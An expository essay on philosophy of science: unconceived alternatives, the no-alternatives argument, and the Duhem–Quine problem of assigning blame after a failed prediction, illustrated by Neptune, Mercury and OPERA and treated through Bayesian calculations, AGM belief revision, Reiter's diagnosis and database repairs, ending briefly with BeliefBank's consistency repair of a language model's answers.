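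The heredity case shows how hard it is to tell in advance which parts of a theory will survive. Galton listed four assumptions that his theory shared with Darwin's, and a cautious observer in 1875 might have believed only these. One was that undeveloped germs persist and pass to offspring, which resembles the way a recessive gene can go unexpressed. Another was that each of the body's enormous number of units has its own separate germ. Galton said that biologists overwhelmingly accepted the underlying idea of such units. In modern genetics, however, nearly all the cells of a body contain the same set of genes, with no separate germ for each. Comparing Darwin's theory with Galton's would not have revealed this error, because both theories contained it.

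### Showing that a cause exists

Darwin was confident in pangenesis, but Novick and Scholl point out in *Presume It Not* that other biologists received it badly, including some who supported his theory of evolution. George Henry Lewes granted in 1868 that it explained the facts better than any earlier attempt, but objected that "all its elements are inferences". The Italian botanist Federico Delpino listed its unknowns: the existence of the gemmules, their two kinds of affinity, and their power to multiply. Darwin publicly called the theory provisional, though in private he felt sure of it. *The Darwin of pangenesis* (2010) adds that Darwin had worked it out in the 1840s, and that by 1868 it did not agree with newer research on cells.

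According to Novick and Scholl, biologists have long required a proposed cause to be a *vera causa*, or true cause. Biologists must show that it exists and that it can produce the effect, and their evidence must be something other than how well it would explain things. Novick and Scholl agree with Stanford that inference to the best explanation is unreliable about remote parts of nature, but deny that biologists depend on it as much as he thinks.

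One example is the discovery that genes are made of DNA. In 1928 Frederick Griffith injected mice with a harmless strain of bacteria and the heat-killed remains of a dangerous strain. Some of the harmless bacteria became dangerous, and their descendants were dangerous too. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues reported that a DNA extract from the dangerous strain was enough to cause the change. Most researchers expected genes to be proteins and suspected that some protein remained in the extract. Avery's group showed that an enzyme that destroys DNA but not protein stopped the effect, and later extracts that were at most 0.02% protein still worked.

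Even so, one sceptic suggested that the DNA might merely protect a tiny amount of active protein. Novick and Scholl admit that this alternative was once unconceived, but they argue that such experiments leave only two kinds of alternative. One is a contaminant that accompanies the DNA, which biologists can look for by purifying the extract further. The other is an unexpected mechanism by which the extract works, which would not conflict with the finding that the extract changes the bacteria.

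Modest claims have fewer unconceived rivals. The claim that something in this extract changes the bacteria leaves the mechanism open, so it will usually be compatible with a true account of the mechanism that nobody has imagined. Pangenesis specified the whole mechanism, so it could be wrong at every step. The defence therefore works best where scientists can isolate a cause and change it, which cosmologists can't do with the first moments of the universe. Novick and Scholl claim the defence only for biology.

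### Searching and finding nothing

Scientists who have looked hard for an alternative without finding one may think that this is itself evidence for their theory. In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015), the philosophers Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger worked out when they are right. Dawid had defended similar reasoning about string theory, a proposed unification of physics that nobody has been able to test directly. In their argument, H is the claim that a theory's observable predictions are correct, and F is the fact that scientists have found no alternative that meets the same requirements and explains the same data. They prove that F raises the probability of H if:

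- nobody is certain how many such alternatives exist;
- finding none becomes less likely as the number of alternatives grows;
- H also becomes less likely as that number grows;
- given the number of alternatives, F has no further bearing on H.

(The full theorem also allows for the difficulty of the problem, which might explain the failure to find alternatives, and assumes that this difficulty is independent of their number. The second and third conditions need a real drop only somewhere, between the same two possible numbers of alternatives.)

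As a simplified example, suppose there is a 40% chance that H has no serious alternatives. H has a probability of 90% if there are none and 20% if there are some, which makes 48% overall. If a search then finds no alternatives, H's probability can rise by an amount that depends on how likely the searchers were to miss alternatives that exist.

| Chance of missing existing alternatives | Probability of H after finding none |
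|---|---|
| 5% | 85% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 95% | 49% |

The theorem guarantees an increase in all three rows, but the increase in the last row is less than one percentage point. Stanford's history is evidence about how likely scientists are to miss alternatives. If they have usually missed them, the no-alternatives argument is valid but adds almost no support for the theory.

Its first condition is also open to dispute. Van Fraassen says that he and his readers already believe there are many unformulated theories that fit the evidence. If someone is certain that there are infinitely many, as there always are with curves through a finite set of points, a failed search can't lower their estimate. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger therefore count only theories that meet certain scientific requirements, but those requirements can be mistaken. A biologist in 1875 who insisted on a separate germ for each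 unit of the body would have excluded the modern theory of heredity from the search.

Several philosophers, including Peter Godfrey-Smith, Samuel Ruhmkorff and Dellsén, have argued that present-day scientific communities are less likely to overlook serious alternatives than earlier ones were. Having more scientists could help. If each of 100 researchers independently had a 5% chance of thinking of an existing alternative, the chance that all would miss it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But if they all had the same training and followed the same leads, the chance would be 95%, the same as for one researcher. Stanford replied in 2015 that professional careers, peer review and large research projects have made science more conservative about theories, so the extra researchers may help less than they would if they thought independently.

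A method that ecologists use to count animals could in principle estimate how many hypotheses scientists have missed. Suppose two teams work separately on the same problem. One lists 20 hypotheses and the other 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hypotheses, so we might guess that its 15 are half of all there are, which makes 30 in total. Between them the teams have listed 25, so about five are missing. The method requires that the teams work independently and that every hypothesis is equally easy to find. If some occur readily to everyone, the lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Hypotheses that neither team could conceive don't affect the estimate.

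The catalogue of inflation theories illustrates the last problem. Its recent update shows that the first version was far from complete, but both versions cover only theories in which a single slowly changing field drove the expansion. If something quite different happened in the early universe, adding more theories of this kind will not reveal it.

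## Which assumption to blame when a prediction fails

A failed prediction can leave a question open even when nobody has a rival theory in mind. In the fruit puzzle, the friend who predicted eight pieces of fruit and counted seven relied on four premises:

- H: the shopper bought two oranges and six apples.
- A₁: the shopper ate nothing on the way home.
- A₂: nothing fell out of the bag.
- A₃: this is the right bag.

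Suppose a hypothesis H and three auxiliary assumptions together entail O, the claim that a bag holds eight pieces. If a count shows that O is false, logic implies only that at least one of the four statements is false. The same reasoning applies to any hypothesis with auxiliary assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ. Four statements can be labelled true or false in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and the count eliminates only the one in which all four are true. H is true in seven of the remaining 15 and false in eight. The count supplies log₂(16/15), or about 0.09 bits, of information.

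Checking the auxiliary assumptions rules out labellings much faster. If the friend establishes that the shopper ate nothing, seven labellings remain. If the friend also establishes that nothing fell out, three remain, and confirming that it is the right bag leaves only one, in which H is false. But each check relies on further assumptions, such as the shopper's honesty about snacks, and the friend could doubt those instead.

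### Duhem's thesis and Quine's thesis

Duhem's main example was the speed of light in water. In Newton's theory, light consists of particles whose paths bend as they enter water because the water attracts them and speeds them up. Light should therefore travel faster in water than in air. The wave theory implies the opposite, and in 1850 Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water. The physicist François Arago thought that such a result would refute the particle theory for good.

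Duhem disagreed, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He held that the experiment showed an error somewhere in "the whole group of propositions accepted by Newton", which included assumptions about how water acts on the particles. He was sure that physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had wanted to. Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in discrete packets partly supports him. These packets are very different from Newton's particles, but Foucault's result is no objection to them.

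Duhem limited his thesis to physics. He argued that a physiologist testing a claim about nerves can take the physics behind thermometers and electrical instruments as settled, whereas a physicist's instruments depend on the science under test. Later philosophers have mostly thought the problem arises in every science. A geneticist who tests what one gene does, for example, has to assume a good deal about what the other genes are doing.

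Quine pictured all our beliefs, even those of mathematics and logic, as a web that touches experience only at its edges. Suppose we believe there are brick houses on Elm Street, but we go there and see none. We could give up the belief, but we could also decide that we are on a different street, that brick doesn't look the way we thought, or that we are hallucinating. Quine thought some of these responses were more sensible than others, and that people prefer the revision that disturbs the web least. This raises the question of what counts as the smallest change.

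The two theses differ in strength as well as scope. Duhem's is that a failed experiment does not show which premise is false. Quine's is that we can keep any statement, "come what may", by changing enough others. According to Ariew, sociologists of science have used names such as "the Duhem thesis" and "the Duhem-Quine thesis" for the claim that any theory can survive any evidence, and some of them conclude that social factors must explain why scientists accept the theories they do. That claim is Quine's, whereas Duhem thought that physicists eventually make reasonable choices, guided by what he called good sense.

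### A planet, a theory and a cable

By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed measurably from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. They had assumed that they knew of every body large enough to affect its orbit noticeably. Some suspected the law of gravity, and George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, wondered whether it held exactly at such distances. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France instead supposed that there was an eighth planet, and each calculated where it would be. In September 1846, Johann Galle searched where Le Verrier had directed him and found Neptune within a degree of the predicted position. Weeks later, William Lassell discovered a moon of Neptune, and astronomers used its orbit to calculate the planet's mass without relying on the motion of Uranus.

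The telescope settled the question because it tested the assumption of an unseen planet separately. Le Verrier had placed the planet about a fifth too far from the sun and given it about twice its actual mass. If his only evidence had been that his calculations fitted the motion of Uranus, nobody would have known that he was right that the planet existed but wrong about its orbit.

Le Verrier tried the same approach on Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the sun, moves slowly around the sun, and the known planets didn't account for all of this movement. The unexplained part is about 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit caused it. An amateur astronomer soon reported a dark spot crossing the sun, and the supposed planet was named Vulcan. But it didn't cross the sun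 when predicted, and eclipse photographs from the early twentieth century showed nothing large enough to explain the movement.

Others changed the law of gravity. Asaph Hall calculated in 1894 that the discrepancy would disappear if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Ernest Brown's work on the moon's motion later ruled this out. In 1915 Einstein derived from general relativity that the perihelion should advance in each orbit by

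6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

radians, where G is the gravitational constant, M the sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the average of Mercury's smallest and largest distances from the sun, and e a measure of how elongated the orbit is. Astronomers already knew all of these numbers, and they give 43 arcseconds per century. Unlike Hall, Einstein had nothing to adjust. The theory also made new predictions about the bending of light, which astronomers tested from 1919 on.

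In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva, had reached its detector at Gran Sasso in Italy, about 730 km away, some 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Either something was wrong with relativity, or there was an error in the distance, the clocks, the assumed time of emission or the delays in the equipment.

Physicists had evidence against blaming relativity. In 1987, light and neutrinos from a star that exploded about 168,000 light-years away had reached the earth within hours of each other. If those neutrinos had traveled at the speed OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years before the light. This wasn't conclusive, because the neutrinos from the star had much less energy than CERN's, and the effect might have depended on energy.

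The collaboration therefore checked its assumptions. The original pulses from CERN had lasted about 10 microseconds, so the result depended on a statistical estimate of when within a pulse each neutrino had started. In the autumn CERN sent pulses lasting only 3 nanoseconds, and the neutrinos still seemed to be about 60 nanoseconds early, so the estimate was not the cause. Early in 2012 the collaboration found a badly connected optical fibre, which had delayed the time signal to the detector's main clock by about 73 nanoseconds. It also found a clock running at slightly the wrong rate, which had caused a smaller error in the other direction.

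A fault that could explain the result may not have caused it. A second detector in the same underground laboratory had recorded some of the same cosmic-ray particles as OPERA, and comparing the records showed that OPERA's timing had shifted by about 73 nanoseconds in 2008 and stayed shifted until the end of 2011. In May 2012 four experiments at Gran Sasso timed a new set of neutrinos, and all four results agreed with the speed of light.

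In all three cases, scientists found evidence, independent of the failed prediction, about a particular premise. But the anomalies themselves did not show which kind of premise was false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes Uranus and Mercury to show that Duhem's good sense offers little help. A sensible astronomer in 1859 had good reason to expect that an unseen planet was disturbing Mercury's orbit, as Neptune had disturbed Uranus's.

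### Can any hypothesis be saved?

Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of science, argued from 1960 on that nobody had shown that every hypothesis can be saved from a failed prediction. Suppose a hypothesis H and an auxiliary assumption A together entail O, but we observe O′ instead. To keep H and explain O′, we need a new assumption A′ that, together with H, entails O′. One such assumption always exists, "either H is false or O′ is true", but it is trivial because it doesn't explain why O′ happened. Grünbaum argued that logic alone doesn't guarantee a non-trivial A′, so anyone who claims that there is one has to produce it in each case.

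He also thought that some hypotheses couldn't be saved at all, such as certain claims about the geometry of a region of space. Heat can distort measuring rods, but it affects iron and wood differently. If rods of different materials agree everywhere in the region, we can conclude that nothing of that kind is distorting them, and their measurements then refute a false claim about the geometry. Their agreement is a good reason to trust the rods, but the inference that nothing is distorting them is inductive, so the refutation doesn't rest on logic alone.

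Laudan accepts Grünbaum's main point and distinguishes two meanings of "reconciling" a theory with the evidence. If it means only removing the contradiction, we can always do it by dropping an auxiliary assumption without replacing it. For example, we could keep Newton's laws after the Mercury observations by dropping the assumption that we know about all the matter near the sun. Newton's laws would then make no definite prediction about Mercury, but they would also no longer explain the parts of its motion that they had explained well. If "reconciling" means deriving the new observation from a non-trivial set of assumptions, nobody has proved that it is always possible. Laudan says Quine conceded this for a time, around 1962.

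Some of Quine's other suggestions do not save the theory. If we rename Oak Street "Elm Street" because Oak Street has brick houses, we can keep the sentence "There are brick houses on Elm Street," but it no longer means what it originally did.

Laudan's broader objection is that "we may keep any theory" has two meanings. It can mean that people are able to keep any theory, which is true but uninteresting, or that it is rational to keep any theory. Showing that a theory and the evidence can be made consistent doesn't establish the second claim, because consistency with the evidence isn't a sufficient reason to believe a theory. According to Laudan, Quine needs the egalitarian thesis, which says that the evidence supports every rival equally well, but Quine never argues for it.

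The objection succeeds against those who infer that evidence does not constrain belief. It is less decisive against Quine, who agreed that many of the possible revisions were ridiculous. Quine thought our reasons for rejecting them, such as simplicity and reluctance to change central beliefs, were practical, while Laudan thinks we can also have evidence against them.

### Dorling's calculation

One way to divide the blame among the assumptions is to use probabilities. The standard example is a calculation that Jon Dorling published in 1979. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling 1982) explains it again in simpler form.

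Compared with the earth's rotation, the moon is very slowly speeding up. In 1787 Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to have explained this with Newton's laws. The earth's orbit is gradually becoming rounder, which changes the sun's effect on the moon. But Laplace had made a mathematical mistake. Adams reopened the calculation in 1853 in *On the Secular Variation of the Moon's Mean Motion*, and Newton's laws turned out to account for only about half of the effect. Astronomers kept Newton's laws and instead questioned the assumption that tides and similar influences had no noticeable effect on the earth's rotation. If tides slow the earth down, days get longer, and the moon seems to speed up when we time it in days.

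Let T be the relevant part of Newton's theory and A the assumption that such influences are negligible. Dorling estimated that a typical astronomer of the time would have given T a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.6, and would have treated them as independent. He then estimated how probable the observed speeding up, E, was in each case:

- If T and A are both true, E cannot happen.
- If A is false, some unknown influence is at work. The chance that it has the right direction and roughly the right size is 1/20, whether or not T is true.
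- If A is true and T is false, some other theory has to explain E. Most rivals to Newton's theory had as much trouble with it as Newton's did. Dorling gave 1/50 of the probability of the rivals to those that would predict an effect of this kind, and again a chance of 1/20 that it would have the right size, which makes 1/1000.

| T | A | Probability before | Probability of E | Product | Probability after |
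|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| false | true | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| false | false | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

Each value in the last column is a product divided by the sum of the products, 0.02006. The probability of T falls from 0.9 to 0.897, while the probability of A falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

The same numbers explain why astronomers had welcomed Laplace's result so warmly. If his calculation had been right, T and A together would have entailed E, and the odds on T would have risen from 9 to 1 to about 270 to 1. The corrected calculation lowers them only to about 8.7 to 1. In this case the probabilities require a scientist to give successes much more weight than failures, even though doing so can look dogmatic.

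In 1982 Dorling also showed which of his numbers matter. The factor of 1/20 appears in every row where E is possible, so it cancels out. The starting probabilities matter less than he had thought. Even if T starts at 0.6 and A at 0.9, T falls only to 0.56, while A falls to 0.067. Newton's theory is protected by the 1/50, which reflects how badly its rivals did. Dorling contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. Rival theories could easily account for rising living standards, so it was harder to save Marx's theory by blaming an auxiliary assumption.

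Dorling's A turned out to be false. Atomic clocks and records of ancient eclipses show that the day is getting longer by nearly two thousandths of a second per century. But the 1/50 is his guess about the opinions of nineteenth-century astronomers, and it has to cover theories nobody had thought of.

### Strevens's formula

The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in 2001 that the usual Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think that the problem has none. His alternative covers observations that affect T only by refuting the combination of T and A. The new probability of T is then

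P(T) × (1 − P(A | T)) / (1 − P(T) × P(A | T)).

This does not require estimating how well rival theories would have predicted the result. It implies that the failure never raises T's probability and lowers it more the more confident we were in A. The drop is proportionally smaller if T was probable to begin with. If we are certain of A, the failure counts entirely against T.

The formula also shows how blame spreads over many assumptions. Suppose T has a probability of 0.9 and the prediction needs ten independent auxiliary assumptions, each with a probability of 0.95. The probability that all ten are true is about 0.6. When the prediction fails, the probability of T falls to about 0.78 and that of each auxiliary assumption to about 0.89. Each of the eleven claims is still probably true, although at least one must be false.

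With a single auxiliary assumption, Strevens's formula gives the same answer as Dorling's calculation with 1 in place of 1/50. The difference can reverse the verdict:

| Before: T, A | After, with Dorling's 1/50: T, A | After, with Strevens's formula: T, A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 | 0.90, 0.003 | 0.78, 0.13 |
| 0.9, 0.99 | 0.75, 0.17 | 0.08, 0.91 |
| 0.6, 0.9 | 0.56, 0.07 | 0.13, 0.78 |

Under Strevens's formula, whichever claim was more probable before the failure is still more probable afterwards. Dorling calls it "quite wrong" to expect this in general. In his moon example, E is fifty times as probable if A is false as it is if A is true and T is false, so E refutes the combination of A and T and also favours blaming A.

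Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's simplifying condition is much stronger than it looks. For the formula to hold for both T and A, the observation must be equally probable in all three remaining cases, provided each has nonzero probability. Strevens defended his treatment in a reply. His formula is a reasonable starting point when nobody can say how well the rivals would have predicted the observation. When such information exists, as it did for the moon, ignoring it can lead us to blame the wrong claim.

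### Starting from different opinions

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, calls Dorling's calculation a "homework problem". Given a case in which scientists blamed an auxiliary assumption, a Bayesian can find probabilities that justify that choice. But if we exchange the roles of T and A throughout, including in the probabilities of E, the same arithmetic leads us to blame Newton's theory. To answer Duhem's question, we must therefore decide which probabilities are correct. Mayo also doubts that a probability of 0.1 is enough for all the theories other than Newton's, including those that nobody had proposed. Hartmann (2024), who defends Bayesian methods, likewise doubts that Dorling's reconstruction would have impressed Imre Lakatos, the philosopher whose account of such episodes it was meant to support.

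Mayo distinguishes having evidence that an auxiliary assumption is false from merely lacking enough evidence that it is true. She thinks the moon's motion by itself put astronomers in the second position, so Dorling's 0.003 overstates what they knew. On her account, scientists should not blame the main theory until the auxiliary assumption has passed a severe test, one that would very probably have exposed an error if there had been one.

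Her example is the eclipse of 1919. One telescope at Sobral in Brazil showed starlight bending by about 0.9 arcseconds near the sun, roughly half what Einstein had predicted. Arthur Eddington argued that the sun's heat had distorted a mirror. He was known to favour Einstein, which made his opponents suspicious, but neither side treated his confidence as evidence. The argument depended on a technical analysis of the measurements.

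Bayesians can accept much of this, because separate tests of an auxiliary assumption also bring people with different starting points closer to agreement. Suppose an advocate gives T a probability of 0.9 and A 0.6, while a sceptic gives T 0.2 and A 0.9. Both treat T and A as independent, and Strevens's formula applies to the failed prediction. Someone then tests A separately and gets a result that is 1,000 times as probable if A is false as if it is true, or the reverse.

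| | Advocate: T, A | Sceptic: T, A |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction fails | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.9 |
| After it fails | 0.78, 0.13 | 0.02, 0.88 |
| After a test that counts against A | 0.90, 0.0001 | 0.20, 0.007 |
| After a test that supports A instead | 0.006, 0.99 | 0.00003, 0.9999 |

After the failed prediction alone, they blame different claims, but after either test they agree on which one to blame. If it is A, they disagree about T almost exactly as they did at the start, because a prediction that depended on a false assumption did not test T. This is roughly what happened with OPERA, where finding the loose fibre removed a reason to doubt relativity without giving anyone a new reason to believe it.

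This agreement depends on both people accepting that the test of A is 1,000 times as likely to come out one way as the other. A sceptic who distrusts the test can blame its auxiliary assumptions. The agreement also fails if either person is certain, because someone who gives A a probability of exactly 1 will blame T whatever any test shows.

Wesley Salmon suggested comparing only the combinations of a theory and its auxiliary assumptions that scientists have actually proposed, which avoids having to assess unknown theories. Newton's laws with the planet Vulcan and general relativity without it both predict the extra 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's perihelion precession, so scientists have to choose between them using other evidence, such as the failed searches for Vulcan.

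General relativity's account of Mercury's orbit also assumed that the sun is almost perfectly round, because a flattened sun would turn the orbit too. In the 1960s, Robert Dicke favoured a rival theory of gravity that predicted slightly less than 43 arcseconds of turning. He and Mark Goldenberg measured the sun's shape and reported enough flattening to account for more than 3 arcseconds, which would have made the total too large when added to general relativity's prediction. Whether physicists doubted the measurement or general relativity depended on which theory they favoured. Later measurements found the sun to be much rounder.

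## Why an inconsistent set of beliefs has more than one smallest repair

The astronomers who studied Uranus and the physicists at Gran Sasso found the faulty premise by testing premises separately. Someone who can't do that can still restore consistency, and a natural policy is to give up no more beliefs than necessary. This policy usually leaves several options.

Suppose Ana is waiting at a station and believes three things:

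- p: The train left on time.
- q: The line was clear.
- The rule: if p and q are both true, then so is r, "The train has arrived".

She then learns that r is false. Her three beliefs entail r, so she can't keep them all, but giving up any one of them is enough.

| Belief given up | Did the train leave on time? | Was the line clear? | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | No | Yes | Yes |
| q | Yes | No | Yes |
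| The rule | Yes | Yes | No |

Each row is a *minimal repair*, a consistent set of beliefs made by giving up no more of an inconsistent set than necessary. In each row, the two beliefs she keeps and the news together entail that the third belief is false.

Perhaps the train left late and the line was also blocked. That would fit the news too, but it isn't a minimal repair because it gives up two beliefs when giving up one would be enough. The policy of changing as little as possible rules it out, though Ana has no evidence against it.

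Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, describes a database containing four claims: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. The bird turns out to be black. Dropping any one of the four claims restores consistency. If the first is dropped, the database could still keep "all European swans except the one in the trap are white", or only "all European swans except some of the Swedish ones are white".

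### Contraction and revision

The standard theory of such changes is the AGM model, which takes its name from the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. It represents a person's beliefs as a *belief set* K, which contains every logical consequence of its members. This is an idealization, since nobody draws every conclusion that follows from their beliefs. The model has three operations:

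- *Expansion*, K + a, adds the statement a and everything that then follows.
- *Contraction*, K ÷ a, removes a, along with enough other beliefs that a no longer follows.
- *Revision*, K * a, adds a and removes whatever is necessary to keep the result consistent.

Revising a set of beliefs by a is the same as contracting it by not-a and then expanding it by a. To revise her beliefs by not-r, for instance, Ana first stops believing r and then adds not-r.

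The difficult step is contraction. A *remainder* of K with respect to r is a subset of K that doesn't imply r, but would if we added any other member of K. Ana's list of three beliefs has three remainders, one for each pair. The belief set that follows from the list has a fourth, because it also contains consequences such as "p if and only if q". The fourth remainder keeps this consequence but gives up both p and q, which leads to the late train on the blocked line. The number of minimal repairs therefore depends on whether we count derived beliefs as worth keeping.

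Keeping one whole remainder loses as little as possible, but it forces Ana into opinions she didn't have before. Suppose she has no opinion on s, "It rained in Lima yesterday". Since she believes r, her belief set contains both "r or s" and "r or not-s". Together these entail r, so no remainder contains both, but every remainder contains one of them because it is as large as possible. Once Ana adds not-r, she must conclude from the one she kept either that it rained in Lima or that it didn't. Gärdenfors reports the general theorem that if we keep a single remainder and then add a statement that contradicts our old beliefs, we end up with an opinion on every sentence in the language.

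The opposite policy is to keep only what all the remainders share. Ana then loses nearly everything, including beliefs that have nothing to do with trains. Suppose she believed that Paris is in France. Her belief set also contains "if Paris is in France, then r", and some remainders keep this conditional and give up the belief about Paris, so the policy discards that belief. According to another theorem that Gärdenfors reports, only the new statement and its consequences survive such a revision.

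We can compare these policies by counting labellings of p, q, r and s.

| Ana's beliefs | Labellings they allow, out of 16 | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 2 | 3 |
| After keeping one remainder | 1 | 4 |
| After keeping what all remainders share | 8 | 1 |

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) solve this with *partial meet contraction*. A *selection function* picks the best remainders, and the person keeps the beliefs that all of them contain. For example, Ana could select the two remainders that lead her to conclude that only q was false, one for each answer about Lima. She would then believe p, the rule, not-q and not-r, and have no opinion about the rain. These beliefs allow two labellings, as many as before the news.

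A contraction satisfies the six postulates for partial meet contraction if and only if some selection function defines it. Selecting the remainders that leave out p or the rule would satisfy the postulates just as well. Gärdenfors thinks it is a mistake to expect logical properties alone to determine a revision.

### Ranking beliefs

Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed ranking beliefs by *epistemic entrenchment*, which measures how useful a belief is in inquiry or deliberation. (Goodman's "entrenchment" applied to words.) The two main requirements are that a statement ranks at least as high as any statement that entails it, and that a conjunction ranks as high as its lowest-ranked part. To revise by not-r, we keep the beliefs that rank above r, add not-r and draw the consequences.

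Ana's three beliefs entail r, so r ranks at least as high as the weakest of them, and she must give up the weakest. If she ranks q lowest and has no independent reason to believe r, she gives up q and keeps p and the rule. If p and q tie for lowest, she gives up both. She can still keep "p or q" if it ranks above r. She then believes that exactly one of p and q is false, but doesn't know which.

Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that these rankings correspond exactly to the contractions that satisfy the six postulates and two more about conjunctions. Anyone who obeys all eight when giving up beliefs therefore behaves as if they had such a ranking. But the requirements allow Ana to rank p, q or the rule lowest.

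The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes a guideline for the ranking that generally places laws of nature above single facts, because laws explain more. This is often sensible, but applying it to the bird in the trap would mean keeping "all European swans are white" and doubting that the bird was a swan. Looking at the bird more closely would be better than either following or ignoring the guideline.

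Counting derived beliefs can also cause trouble. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, and then learns that the book is a novel. She stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. Later, a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. *Recovery*, one of the six postulates, requires her to believe in both the son and the daughter again, because the contraction kept a consequence of her old beliefs, "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter", which she had no separate reason to believe.

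Philosophers and computer scientists have studied *belief bases*, which contain only the beliefs a person holds independently. Two people can accept the same statements on different bases, and so revise them differently when they learn something new. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, but Bob infers the second from the first and his belief that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it, while Bob expects her not to.

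### Counting the repairs

A list of n separate contradictory pairs has 2ⁿ minimal repairs, because we can keep either member of each pair. Ten pairs give 1,024 repairs and a hundred give about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Choosing one repair takes n bits of information that the list doesn't contain. If Ana held three beliefs of the same kind about each of ten late trains, and the beliefs about one train had no connection to those about another, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 minimal repairs.

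Overlapping conflicts can produce even more minimal repairs. Suppose twenty people each say they were in a lifeboat, and we know it never held more than ten. Any ten of the claims could be true together, but no more than ten, so a minimal repair drops ten claims, and there are 184,756 ways to choose them. This is the maximum for twenty beliefs, because no minimal repair contains another, and Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that no larger family of subsets has this property.

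In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) gave a way to find all the minimal repairs when a machine is faulty. The beliefs we might give up are assumptions that particular components work. A *conflict set* is a set of components that can't all be working, given how the machine is built and what it did. A *hitting set* contains at least one member of every conflict set. Reiter proved that the minimal repairs, which he called diagnoses, are exactly the hitting sets that stop being hitting sets if any component is removed.

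His main example is a circuit that adds three binary digits. It has five parts: X₁, X₂, A₁, A₂ and O₁. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum digit of 0 and a carry digit of 1, but it outputs 1 and 0. If X₁ and X₂ both worked, the sum digit would be right, and if X₁, A₂ and O₁ all worked, the carry digit would be right. The smallest conflict sets are therefore {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, A₂, O₁}. There are three minimal ways to hit both:

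- X₁ alone
- X₂ and A₂
- X₂ and O₁

All three sets are minimal in the sense that dropping a component from any of them leaves a contradiction, but they differ in size. Anyone who prefers the fewest faults will blame X₁, which is reasonable if all components are equally reliable. If each fails independently 1% of the time, and a faulty component always gives the wrong output, X₁ alone is 99 times as probable as either pair. But if X₁ fails only once in 100,000 times, each pair is about ten times as probable as X₁ alone.

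A reading from inside the circuit would do more to identify the fault than a preference for one diagnosis over another. X₁ should output 1. If it outputs 0, X₁ is faulty, and its fault explains both wrong digits. If it outputs 1, X₂ must be faulty, and a reading from A₂ would then distinguish between the two remaining diagnoses.

Reiter also described an algorithm that builds the hitting sets step by step. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed that it could miss some diagnoses and published a corrected version.

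### Databases that contradict themselves

Databases often contain contradictions, for instance after two companies merge their records. Suppose a table has two rows for Ben, one listing his salary as $50,000 and the other as $60,000. If each employee can have only one salary, there are two minimal repairs, and each deletes one of Ben's rows.

In 1999, Marcelo Arenas, Leopoldo Bertossi and Jan Chomicki proposed that a database should return only *consistent answers*, meaning those that every minimal repair gives. Ben's department, sales, is a consistent answer, and so is the claim that he earns at least $50,000, but neither exact salary is. This method preserves more information than deleting every row involved in a contradiction, which would remove Ben from the database.

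The same policy would help Ana if she applied it to her list of three beliefs. Each of the three is dropped in some repair, but "p or q" follows from every repair, because at most one of p and q is false in each row of her table. She lost "p or q" when she kept only what all remainders of her full belief set shared.

A table with 1,000 employees like Ben has about 10³⁰¹ repairs, but we can find his department by looking only at his own rows. For some questions that combine several tables, deciding whether every repair gives the same answer is coNP-complete, so no one knows a method that is fast in all cases.

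An answer that holds in every repair can still be false. In every repair of the table, Ben earns either $50,000 or $60,000, but both rows may be wrong. Repairs that only delete rows can't introduce a salary that nobody entered.

### Repairing a language model's answers

Language models also give contradictory answers. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to repair the answers of Macaw, a question-answering model, by assigning a penalty to each reversed answer and each broken rule. If Macaw's answer that a poodle is a dog has confidence 0.9, reversing it adds a penalty of 0.9. Breaking the rule that dogs have tails adds 0.8. A program called a *weighted MaxSAT solver* then labels each answer true or false so that the total penalty is as low as possible. Because this labelling can break rules, it may still contain contradictions.

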